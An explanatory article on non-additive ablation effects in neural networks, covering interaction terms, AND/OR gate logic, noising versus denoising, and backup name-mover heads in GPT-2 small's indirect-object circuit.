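# Redundancy, backup components and self-repair as sources of non-additive ablation effects

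## What is an ablation effect, and when do two of them add up?

Ablation is a way to find out what the parts of a trained neural network do. A researcher overwrites the output of one part, runs the network again on the same inputs, and compares the new answers with the old ones. The lesion study is an older counterpart in neuroscience. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), if damage to a brain region produces a behavioural deficit, neuroscientists assume that the region helped to produce the behaviour. In an artificial network the damage is exact and reversible, so researchers can ablate each part alone or in combination with others.

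The loss from removing two parts together often differs from the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. Researchers call this difference an interaction. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports an early example in a small network that classifies digits. Removing one pair of units made the network misclassify more than half of the sixes, although it had classified those same sixes correctly when either unit was removed alone. In language models, known sources of interactions include backup components that take over when another component is removed and components that suppress another component's signal.

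### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

Much of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that could come next. It starts with a vector representing the token at each position. GPT-2 small, a widely studied model, uses vectors of 768 numbers and has twelve layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units that works on one position at a time.

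Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector and adds it to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step at layer l as

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where z is the stream, a the output of the attention block and m the output of the MLP. The attention output is itself a sum. An attention block consists of several heads (twelve per layer in GPT-2 small) that run in parallel. The usual textbook description joins their results and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products. One can therefore speak of what a single head adds to the stream.

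After the last layer, the model divides the stream by σ, a measure of the stream's size. This step is called the final normalisation. The model then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The normalisation matters for everything that follows because σ depends on all the components at once.

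### What goes in the place of a removed component

A transformer has no value that stands for "no output" (Oskin, 2026, *Through the Looking Glass*), so an ablation has to replace the component's output with some other value. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a sample of inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. McGrath and colleagues took resample replacements from 15 alternative prompts because the effect varied a good deal from one prompt to the next.

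A stricter variant takes the inserted value from an input that points to the wrong answer. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this counterfactual ablation and notes that the inserted value is misleading as well as uninformative. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), zeroing a head removes its average output as well as the part that varies with the input, and the resulting off-distribution damage makes the head look more important than it is.

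Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale, where +1 is the component's intact signal about the answer, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal that belongs to the opposite answer. Where zero and mean ablation fall on this scale depends on the data and varies from prompt to prompt, so two researchers who "remove" the same head may have removed different amounts of its signal.

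### Damage, direct effect and total effect

To measure damage, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, for instance "Paris" minus "Rome" after "The capital of France is". The raw logit of "Paris" is less reliable. Removing components shrinks the stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller σ and logits across the vocabulary grow together. Oskin reports that on GPT-2 the ratio of measured to predicted loss came out negative in raw logits, which makes no sense as a measure of damage. A shift common to both answers cancels out of the difference. A rescaling still multiplies the difference, but its effect is much smaller there.

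Write F for the logit difference, averaged over a set of prompts. The damage from ablating a set of components S is

D(S) = F(intact) − F(S ablated).

Positive damage means the model did worse on this measure without the components. Damage can also be negative, which means the model did better without them.

Damage in this sense is a total effect, measured by changing one component and letting everything after it recompute. The direct effect is the change in the output when one component changes and all the others keep their values from the intact run, so that only the component's own addition to the final sum is missing. McGrath and colleagues show that as long as σ also keeps its intact value, the logits are a linear function of the component outputs, and a component's direct effect is its output vector multiplied by the final matrix.

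A component's total and direct effects can differ greatly. In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because what they add matters only as input to later layers. The direct effect can also be larger than the total effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, whose ablation lowers that logit by only 0.2 because changes elsewhere in the model make up the other 0.3. They call this offsetting response self-repair.

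### The interaction between two ablations

For two components i and j, the interaction is

I(i,j) = D({i,j}) − D({i}) − D({j}).

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) uses the same formula and sign convention for two groups of heads instead of two single components. A pair is additive when I is zero. I is positive when removing both does more damage than the two separate removals added together, for example because either component can do the job alone. If the joint removal does less damage than that sum, such as when the job needs both components, I is negative.

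Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.0 on some task. Head A contributes 0.8, head B contributes 0.5, the rest of the model contributes 1.7, and nothing later in the model depends on either head. Without A the difference is 2.2, so D({A}) = 0.8. Without B it is 2.5, so D({B}) = 0.5. Without both it is 1.7, so D({A,B}) = 1.3. The interaction is 1.3 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.

The sign of an effect needs care when a removal improves performance. In the digit classifier, removing units 5 and 10 together raised the number of correctly classified fives by 5.16 percentage points, while removing them one at a time raised it by 3.14 and 0.45. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* describes the joint effect as exceeding the sum, which is true of its size. But measured as damage, the effects are −5.16, −3.14 and −0.45, so the interaction is −1.57.

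*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) splits the joint effect of ablating a set of components exactly into single effects, a term for every pair, a term for every triple, and so on up to the full set. Three components can therefore be additive in every pair but have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their single effects, because the triple term can be nonzero.

Ablation effects in real networks can be nearly additive or far from additive, sometimes within the same model. *Accordion* (2026) studies a language model that runs some of its layers a second time to gain depth. It measures damage as the rise in prediction error (negative log-likelihood, in thousandths of a nat per token) when a layer's second pass contributes nothing. For layers 7 to 9, removing the second passes one at a time raised the error by a total of 24.65, while removing all three together raised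 it by only 8.07. Across four triplets of adjacent layers, the joint effect was 15 to 33 percent of the sum of the separate effects. Across four triplets of layers spaced apart, it was 96 to 103 percent. These are only eight triplets in one model, but the components are all of the same kind, and only the choice of layers differs.

The sum of separate damages is easy to confuse with the sum of direct effects, which can be measured without ablation. Oskin compared the summed direct effects with the joint damage on a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions to a prediction lowered the target logit by 42, 50 and 47 percent of the summed contributions, respectively. (These are raw logits, but on this model the raw drop and a difference-based measure mostly agreed.) The shortfall shows that the remaining components changed what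 they computed. It does not give the value of I for any pair, because the damage from ablating each component alone may already be smaller than its direct effect.

### Why the effects might add, and why they might not

The architecture gives reason to expect additivity. Components add their outputs to a shared stream, and the last step from stream to logits is linear apart from the division by σ. If a model consisted only of that final sum, with σ fixed, every interaction would be zero. Two heads may also not interact before that final step. Elhage and colleagues note that a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much wider stream, so two heads can easily write to separate parts of it.

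More generally, for any smooth function, changing two components very slightly changes the output by nearly the sum of the two separate effects. To leading order, the difference is the product of the two small changes and a mixed second derivative, which measures how much the effect of one component changes as the other moves. Erramilli derives a bound on this error that grows with the size of the intervention. An ablation is a large intervention because it removes a component's whole output at once, so this argument doesn't guarantee that the effects of two ablations nearly add up.

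The curvature has several sources. MLP units take a weighted sum of the stream and pass it through a function with a bend in it. Attention multiplies two things that both depend on the stream, namely where a head attends and what it copies from there, so if one earlier component affects the first and another affects the second, their effects multiply. Even heads in the last layer meet in the final normalisation. For a head with nothing after it except that normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

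change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect,

where S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. With an original logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.3 to the logit, which is enough to hide much of the loss of a head worth 0.5.

A single nonlinear unit is enough to stop the ablation effects in the worked example from adding up. Suppose a later MLP unit receives the combined signal of A and B, which is 1.3 when both are present, and outputs whatever exceeds 0.8. Its output is 0.5 in the intact model and zero if either head is removed. The unit may add that output to the logit difference or subtract it.

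| Later unit | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Adds its output | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Subtracts its output | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | +0.5 |

Both heads contribute what they did before, and each of the three ablated runs has the same score in every row. Only the intact score changes, and the interaction changes with it.

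### The tempting inference

We might naturally treat the interaction as a clue to how the network is organised. On this view, two components contribute independently if their damages add. If the damages don't add, the components belong to one mechanism and their effects pass through a shared bottleneck, a single intermediate component or representation that lies on both routes to the output. This view is appealing because signals that go through the same nonlinear stage usually combine non-additively there, while signals on separate routes meet only in the final sum.

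Psychologists have reasoned similarly about reaction times since Saul Sternberg introduced the additive-factors method in 1969. *Reading Aloud* states that two experimental factors influence separate stages of processing if their effects on reaction time are additive, and at least one common stage if they interact. *The cognitive chronometric architecture of reading aloud* applies this rule to word naming and treats a larger-than-additive interaction as a sign of a common system. In *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (2013), Sternberg replies to critics who took additivity to imply separate stages, and holds that it supports that hypothesis but does not imply it.

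Research on neural networks has made a looser version of the same inference, from the pattern of damage to the independence of the parts. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from trained image classifiers. Deleting any one layer from a conventional 15-layer network, in which data can take only one path, reduced its performance to chance. A 110-layer residual network, whose layers add to a running sum as a transformer's do, performed almost as well after most single deletions, and its error rose smoothly as more modules were deleted. Veit and colleagues concluded that the many paths through such a network do not strongly depend on each other. A smooth rise in error is weaker evidence of independence than I = 0 for particular pairs.

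Some read a large interaction as a sign of redundancy rather than unity. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found that ablating a group of linked attention heads together damaged a model's ability to continue repeated sequences far more than ablating the group's parts separately, and it calls such non-additivity "the signature of redundancy". On this reading, the heads provide several routes to the answer, and the damage stays small until an ablation removes enough of them.

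## How do components that are both needed differ from components that can replace each other?

The interaction is negative when a task needs both components and positive when either one is enough. These signs are easiest to follow when each component is either fully present (1) or fully ablated (0). The pair then has four possible scores, v(11), v(10), v(01) and v(00), where v(10) is the model's score with A present and B ablated.

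| | AND | OR | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(11), both present | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| v(10), only A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v(01), only B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v(00), neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D({A}) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D({B}) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D({A,B}) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| I(A,B) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In the AND column, removing either A or B alone lowers the score by the full point. These two drops add up to 2, although the score can fall by only 1. In the OR column, removing one component lowers the score only if the other has also been removed.

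The same wiring can produce all three columns. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads each output a constant 1 into one later unit. The unit applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let x be the sum of the two heads' outputs. If the unit computes ReLU(x − 1), it outputs 1 only when both heads are present. If it computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), one head is enough and the other adds nothing. For the plain sum, they raised one head's output to 1.5 and used ReLU(x), which gives 2.5 with both heads and 1 or 1.5 with one.

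### Chains, bottlenecks and backups

Two components in a chain behave like an AND pair. Suppose head A finds a name in the text and head B copies whatever A found into the answer, so that A affects the score only through B. Once B is removed, removing A as well changes nothing, so D({A,B}) = D({B}) and the interaction is −D({A}). The interaction is also negative between any component whose removal lowers the score and a bottleneck that its whole signal must pass through. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured negative interactions of this kind between earlier and later heads in GPT-2 small.

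The interaction between two components upstream of the same bottleneck can have either sign. If the bottleneck needs both signals at once, as the ReLU(x − 1) unit does, the components form an AND pair. If it saturates as soon as one signal arrives, they form an OR pair.

A positive interaction can occur without a bottleneck. Suppose head A adds 1 to the logit difference, while head B reads A's output and adds 1 only when A's signal is missing. Both heads write directly into the final sum. The score is 1 with both heads or either one alone, and 0 with neither, as in the OR column.

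Real backups tend to be partial. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) suggest thinking of backup heads as lossy OR gates that restore roughly 0.7 of the lost effect, a figure they take from McGrath and colleagues. Suppose A adds X, and B adds 0.7X only when A is ablated. Then D({A}) is 0.3X, D({B}) is 0 and D({A,B}) is X. The interaction is 0.7X, the amount B restores when only A is ablated.

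### Removing from a full model, adding to an empty one

The signs reverse if a researcher starts with neither component and adds them. In an AND pair, adding A alone gains nothing and adding B alone gains nothing, but adding both gains 1. In an OR pair, each component gains 1 on its own, and the two together still gain only 1. The excess of the joint gain over the separate gains is

v(11) − v(10) − v(01) + v(00),

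which is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Writing the damages in I as differences of scores gives the same expression with a minus sign in front. The network and its four scores are the same in both calculations, and only the starting point differs.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both forms in one paper. When they compare a single component with the rest of the model, they use the adding form, which is positive for AND. When they ablate pairs of components, they use a quantity equal to I, which is negative for AND.

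The word "synergy" is confusing partly because it can describe both kinds of pair. It fits an AND pair when one thinks of building a model up, because the two components achieve more together than they do separately. It also seems to fit an OR pair when both components are removed, because the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses "complementary" in the AND sense. Its test system has 24 components with a known organisation, including three redundant pairs, which keep working if either member survives, and three complementary pairs, which contribute only while both members are active. In this system, a positive interaction indicates redundancy and a negative one indicates synergy, which agrees with the truth tables.

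Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, uses "redundancy" and "synergy" the other way round. The paper studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ablated internal features (directions in the residual stream that a separate tool had identified) in groups of three and measured how strongly features in a late layer changed. For features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect averaged 0.59 of the sum of the three separate effects, compared with an earlier figure of 0.74 for pairs. Of 5,000 measured effects, 94.1 percent were smaller than the sum, which Kendiukhov calls redundancy, and 0.14 percent were larger, which Kendiukhov calls synergy. The paper concludes that the model has no gates that need several of these features at once.

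The truth tables do not support that conclusion. AND gates would produce ratios below 1, ideally 1/2 for two components and 1/3 for three, while interchangeable components would push the ratio above 1. Kendiukhov also found that removing a third feature changed little once two were gone, and in an AND gate it would change nothing. The features in each triplet came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so they may plausibly form a chain in which removing the early feature already disturbs the later ones. The later features may well repeat information from the earlier ones, which could be called redundancy, but that does not mean the later features can replace the earlier ones. The experiment also measured the size of changes in other features rather than damage to a task, so it does not establish AND gates either.

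*Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) interprets a similar pattern in the opposite way. Removing a decorrelation mechanism from its image classifier lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, removing an associative memory lowered it by 3.2, and removing both lowered it by 7.0. The combined loss is 1.7 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses, so I = −1.7. The paper calls its components "mutually reinforcing", while Kendiukhov would call the same shortfall redundancy. Because the labels vary so much, it is safer to recompute the sign of I from the scores.

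### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

In a real model, researchers can also either disrupt a working behaviour or try to restore a disrupted one. They choose two prompts that differ in one key fact, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and treat one as clean and the other as corrupted. In noising, they run the model on the clean prompt but replace a component's output with its output from the corrupted run, then check how much of the behaviour is lost. This is resample ablation with a chosen replacement. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt, insert a component's clean output, and check how much of the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric, because noising tests whether a component is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

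Components that are both needed act like the inputs of an AND gate, and components that can replace each other act like the inputs of an OR gate. Noising patches corrupted activations into a clean run, and denoising patches clean activations into a corrupted run. In an AND gate, noising either input breaks the output, but denoising one input does nothing because the other is still corrupted. In an OR gate, noising one input does nothing because the other is still clean, while denoising either one restores the output. Noising one component at a time therefore finds the inputs of AND gates, and denoising one at a time finds those of OR gates. This pairing is easy to reverse by mistake, as a figure caption in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) does when it links patching corrupted activations into a clean circuit with sufficiency and OR.

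In terms of the four scores, noising A measures v(11) − v(01), and denoising A measures v(10) − v(00). I equals the denoising effect minus the noising effect. This holds only if A and B are the only things that differ between the two runs and neither responds to the other. In a whole network, the corrupted prompt changes many components at once, so the comparison measures how A interacts with all of them.

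In a chain, noising and denoising can pick out different components, because a later component recomputes its output from whatever it receives. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the two words together into the answer. Noising shows that both words, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient, because its clean output already contains the results of everything before it. Restoring the head alone fails because "Peace" is still corrupted.

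But if the neuron depended only on the head, restoring the head would also restore the neuron, and denoising would find both. The ablation interaction between them would still be negative, since ablating either one loses the answer. A component can therefore succeed in denoising just by passing a clean signal along a chain, so its success does not show that it can replace another component.

### Sorting the edges of a circuit into gates

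Chen and colleagues use noising and denoising together to sort connections into three types. Their work is in circuit discovery, which treats a network as a graph whose nodes are components. An edge joins two components when the output of one feeds the other, and a circuit is a subset of edges that accounts for some task. Most discovery methods find the circuit by noising edges and discarding those whose noising makes little difference. This is unreliable when two edges can replace each other, because noising only one of them may have little effect.

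A gate describes how senders combine at one receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all its senders are. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately to a sum. An ADDER gate may have a single sender, while the other two need at least two.

Their first corollary is that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. The reasoning for AND and OR is the same as Heimersheim and Nanda's. Both methods recover ADDER gates because corrupting one sender always lowers the sum and restoring one always raises it.

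A method that cannot recover a whole gate may still find part of it. Greedy search tests edges one at a time and leaves the discarded ones corrupted. In an OR gate, it discards the first edge because corrupting that edge alone does no harm. The second edge then becomes necessary, so the search keeps whichever edge it tests last. A method that estimates each edge's effect with all other edges intact finds neither.

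The second corollary concerns the smallest circuit that meets a given standard. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output on its own. It is complete if removing it destroys the model's performance.

| Smallest circuit that is | Edges from AND gates | Edges from OR gates | Edges from ADDER gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | All | Any one per gate | All |
| Complete | Any one per gate | All | All |

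An OR gate works as long as one of its senders remains, so breaking it requires removing all of them. An AND gate needs all its senders and breaks if any one is removed. Every sender of an ADDER matters both for keeping it working and for breaking it. Because an OR gate needs only one sender, a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour almost perfectly and still omit half of each redundant pair.

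Chen and colleagues label the edges by running the same discovery method twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit get the label AND, edges that appear only in the denoising circuit get the label OR, and edges in both get the label ADDER.

They checked the labels in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each receiver, they removed one or two edges with the same label, 30 times, and measured the change in the model's output probabilities using KL divergence. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one.

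The AND result is better evidence than the OR result. An edge is labeled OR partly because noising it alone made little difference, so the small effect of removing one OR edge mostly follows from the selection rule. The rule for AND edges does not require the second removal to be harmless.

The labels also depend on how many edges each run may keep. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are labelled AND. If the denoising circuit is larger, ADDER edges are labelled OR instead. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. The mismatch was acceptable when the two were about equal in size, so they assumed equal sizes from then on. This convention is reasonable, but it means that each circuit must have the same number of edges that the other lacks. A balance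 between AND and OR edges could therefore come from the method rather than the network.

The measured proportions differ considerably between discovery methods, so none of them can be taken as the share of redundancy in GPT-2 small. A greedy search called ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, gave far fewer OR edges. EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep, gave few AND or OR edges and many ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues attribute the last result to EdgePruning valuing edges one at a time. If an AND gate contributes 0.8 to the output, each of its two edges gets a share of only 0.4, so the method is more likely to prune them.

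The contributions to the output were more consistent. Across three tasks and all three methods, replacing whole ADDER gates changed the output most, while replacing AND and OR gates had smaller effects that were about equal to each other. If this holds up, the additive part of these circuits contributes most of the output, and the gates that produce interactions add to it.

Chen and colleagues also compared the gates that ACDC found on the sentence task with the roles that earlier researchers had assigned to individual heads. Receivers in AND gates nearly always took their input from heads with different roles, while receivers in OR gates took theirs almost entirely from heads with the same role. For example, one AND receiver, a head that continues repeated patterns, needed edges both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that carry the preceding word. OR gates also spanned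 the fewest layers, and ADDER gates spanned the most. They conclude that OR gates tend to link backup or interchangeable paths for one function. The roles came from separate work, so the labelling procedure did not create this pattern. However, the evidence comes from one task in one small model, and two heads with the same role may not be fully interchangeable.

Circuits found with both interventions include the OR edges, so removing one of these circuits damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. They also varied less across 30 random seeds. However, they were only about as faithful as the noising circuits, so Chen and colleagues describe the benefit as mainly theoretical.

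### Does every circuit reduce to three gates?

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates. Whether this is true depends on what a sum may contain. Let a and b be 1 when A and B are present and 0 when they are not. Any four scores whatsoever then satisfy

v = v(00) + αa + βb + γab,

where α and β are the gains from adding A or B alone, and γ is the excess of the joint gain. The product ab is an AND gate, so every pair is a weighted sum with an AND term in it. If the weights may be negative, the claim holds for every possible pair, and no measurement of the four scores could count against it.

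Such a decomposition is also not unique, because an OR gate is itself a + b − ab. Take the earlier worked example with the subtracting unit, where the scores were 2.5 with both heads, 2.2 without A, 2.5 without B and 1.7 without either. One can write them as

1.7 + 0.8a + 0.5b − 0.5(a AND b),

or as

1.7 + 0.3a + 0.5(a OR b).

The first expression describes two independent contributions and a suppressor, and the second describes two partly interchangeable heads. Both give the same four scores, so ablating the heads separately and together cannot distinguish the two descriptions.

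The claim is false if the weights have to be positive. AND, OR and positive sums never fall when an input is added, but real networks contain components that lower the score. Suppose A produces the answer unless B is present to block it. The score is then 1 with A alone and 0 in the other three cases. Starting from the intact pair, removing A leaves the score at 0, removing B raises it to 1, and removing both leaves it at 0. The interaction is 0 − 0 + 1 = +1, the same as for an OR gate, although B cannot replace A. The labelling procedure would also give the two edges different labels. A's edge is labelled OR because denoising A changes the output but noising it does not. B's edge is labelled AND because noising B changes the output but denoising it does not. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interactions in GPT-2 small in which one head's harmful effect depends on another head,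 and they note that such pairs do not fit the AND/OR classification.

The gate labels also differ from the interactions in that they describe how signals meet at one receiver, while I describes what happens to the final output when two components are missing. In a pure chain, each receiver has a single sender, and both noising and denoising find the edge, so the edge is labeled ADDER. But two components of the same chain have a negative interaction, as an AND pair does. Chen and colleagues assume that each receiver connects directly to the output, because further gates in between make it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

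With three components, the sign of a pair's interaction can depend on the third. Suppose a task succeeds whenever at least two of A, B and C are present. In the intact model, removing one component does nothing and removing any two causes failure, so every pair has an interaction of +1 and looks redundant. If C is already removed, the task needs both A and B, so their interaction becomes −1. Noising a single component in the intact model has no effect, and neither does denoising a single component when all three are corrupted, so neither test detects this two-out-of-three gate. The gate can still be written as an OR of three AND gates, but each component then belongs to two of them, and an index that averages I over contexts would mix positive and negative values.

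## What happened when researchers removed the name-moving heads in GPT-2 small?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented backup heads in a language model. The paper studies how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Chen and colleagues later tested their gate labels on the same task.

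A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and answering with the one that is left. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of sentences.

### How the circuit arrives at "Mary"

Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards from the logits. For each head, they ran the model on an IOI sentence but replaced what the head sent directly to the logits with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names. This method, which they call path patching, measures roughly the head's direct effect, but also includes routes through MLPs. After finding the heads that act on the logits, they used the same method to look for the heads that act on those heads.

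The resulting circuit had 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Give the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
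| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Affect the answer directly once the name movers are gone |

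Wang and colleagues also had evidence for the name movers that didn't come from ablation. On average, these heads gave 0.59 of their attention to the right name. The researchers also fed the representation of a name through the matrix that determines what a head copies, and checked whether that name was among the top five predictions. It was more than 95 percent of the time for all three name movers, and less than 20 percent of the time for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the matrix for the negative name movers, the name was in the top five 98 percent of the time.

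This circuit is a chain with several heads at each stage. If the description is right, heads from successive stages should interact negatively, and name movers should interact positively with their backups.

### Removing the name movers

Most classes of heads contain several that behave similarly, so Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once and expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, or about 0.18.

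The researchers used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps information about the sentence's grammar but removes information about which name is correct and whether a name occurs twice. Averaging over IOI sentences would have kept the information about repetition, since every IOI sentence repeats a name. They avoided zero ablation because later components may rely on a head's average output, and because zero ablation gave noisy results in their tests.

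The name movers' large direct effects suggest that they mattered, even though removing them caused a drop of only 5 percent. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the path patching with the name movers already ablated. They found that other heads now had a direct effect on the logits, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". They suggested that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, might have caused this backup behaviour, but left the question open.

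Of the eight heads, four behave much like name movers in the intact model. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One attends mostly to the first "John" and copies it, and one follows the subject of the clause, which here is the second "John". Wang and colleagues chose the heads by their direct effect after the knockout. A head can meet this criterion without changing its behavior, so a "backup" head doesn't necessarily respond to the loss of the name movers.

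### Testing whether the circuit is complete

A circuit can be faithful and still omit redundant heads. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their full circuit, its logit difference was within 0.46 of the whole model's. A smaller circuit with no backup heads or negative name movers came within 0.1. The smaller circuit is slightly better on this measure, although it lacks the backup heads that keep the task going when the name movers fail.

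They therefore added a test of completeness. Take any set K of heads in the circuit, and remove K both from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the two should still perform alike, so the gap

|F(circuit without K) − F(model without K)|

should be small for every K. The gap is large if, for example, the circuit contains only one of two redundant routes and K is that route.

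This gap is closely related to the interaction. Let O be all the attention heads outside the circuit. Running the circuit alone means ablating O, so

F(model without K) − F(circuit without K) = D(K and O) − D(K) = D(O) + I(K,O).

D(O) is 0.46, the amount by which the full circuit falls short of the model. Any gap much larger than that must therefore come from an interaction between the removed heads and the heads outside the circuit.

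Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built greedily, one head at a time, to make the gap as large as possible. The full circuit had only small gaps for the random subsets and whole classes, while the smaller circuit failed on these tests. But the greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09 in the full circuit, or 87 percent of the model's logit difference. By the formula above, a gap of 3.09 implies an interaction of at least 2.6 in magnitude. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not usually interpret them, so large interactions remain unexplained even in the best-studied circuit of its kind.

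### The arithmetic of a backup

A real backup may contribute to the intact model, unlike one modelled as a lossy OR gate, which writes nothing until the primary is gone. Suppose a primary head adds 3 to the logit difference. A backup adds 0.5 while the primary is present and 2.5 once it is gone. The rest of the model adds 1 in every case.

| Run | Primary | Backup | Rest | Score | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
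| Intact | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | |
| Without the primary | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Without the backup | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Without both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |

The interaction is 3.5 − 1 − 0.5 = +2, which equals the increase in the backup's output. This holds for any numbers. If the primary writes p, and the backup's output goes from b to b′ when the primary is removed, then the damage is p + b − b′ from removing the primary, b from removing the backup and p + b from removing both. The interaction is b′ − b, because p cancels out. The size of the interaction therefore measures only how strongly the backup responds.

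Ablating one head at a time underestimates both heads. Ablating the primary makes a difference of only 1, although it writes 3, and ablating the backup makes a difference of only 0.5, although it can supply 2.5.

We can also measure the backup's response by removing the primary while holding the backup at the 0.5 it wrote in the intact model. The score is then 1.5, compared with 3.5 when the backup can respond. The difference of 2 again equals b′ − b, so in this example the increase in the backup's direct contribution, the extra loss from freezing it, and the interaction are all equal. They can differ in a real model, because the contribution from the rest of the model doesn't stay at 1.

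### Measuring the joint damage

Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout and took the other measurements needed to calculate an interaction. They used a single sentence template and zero ablation, with four random samples of 96 prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the model's logit difference on these prompts from 2.57 to 2.29.

| Heads removed | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Difference |
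|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven single removals added together. If we treat the name movers as one component and the backups as another, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. The damage from removing an equally large random set of heads was approximately additive, so removing many heads at once doesn't by itself explain the excess.

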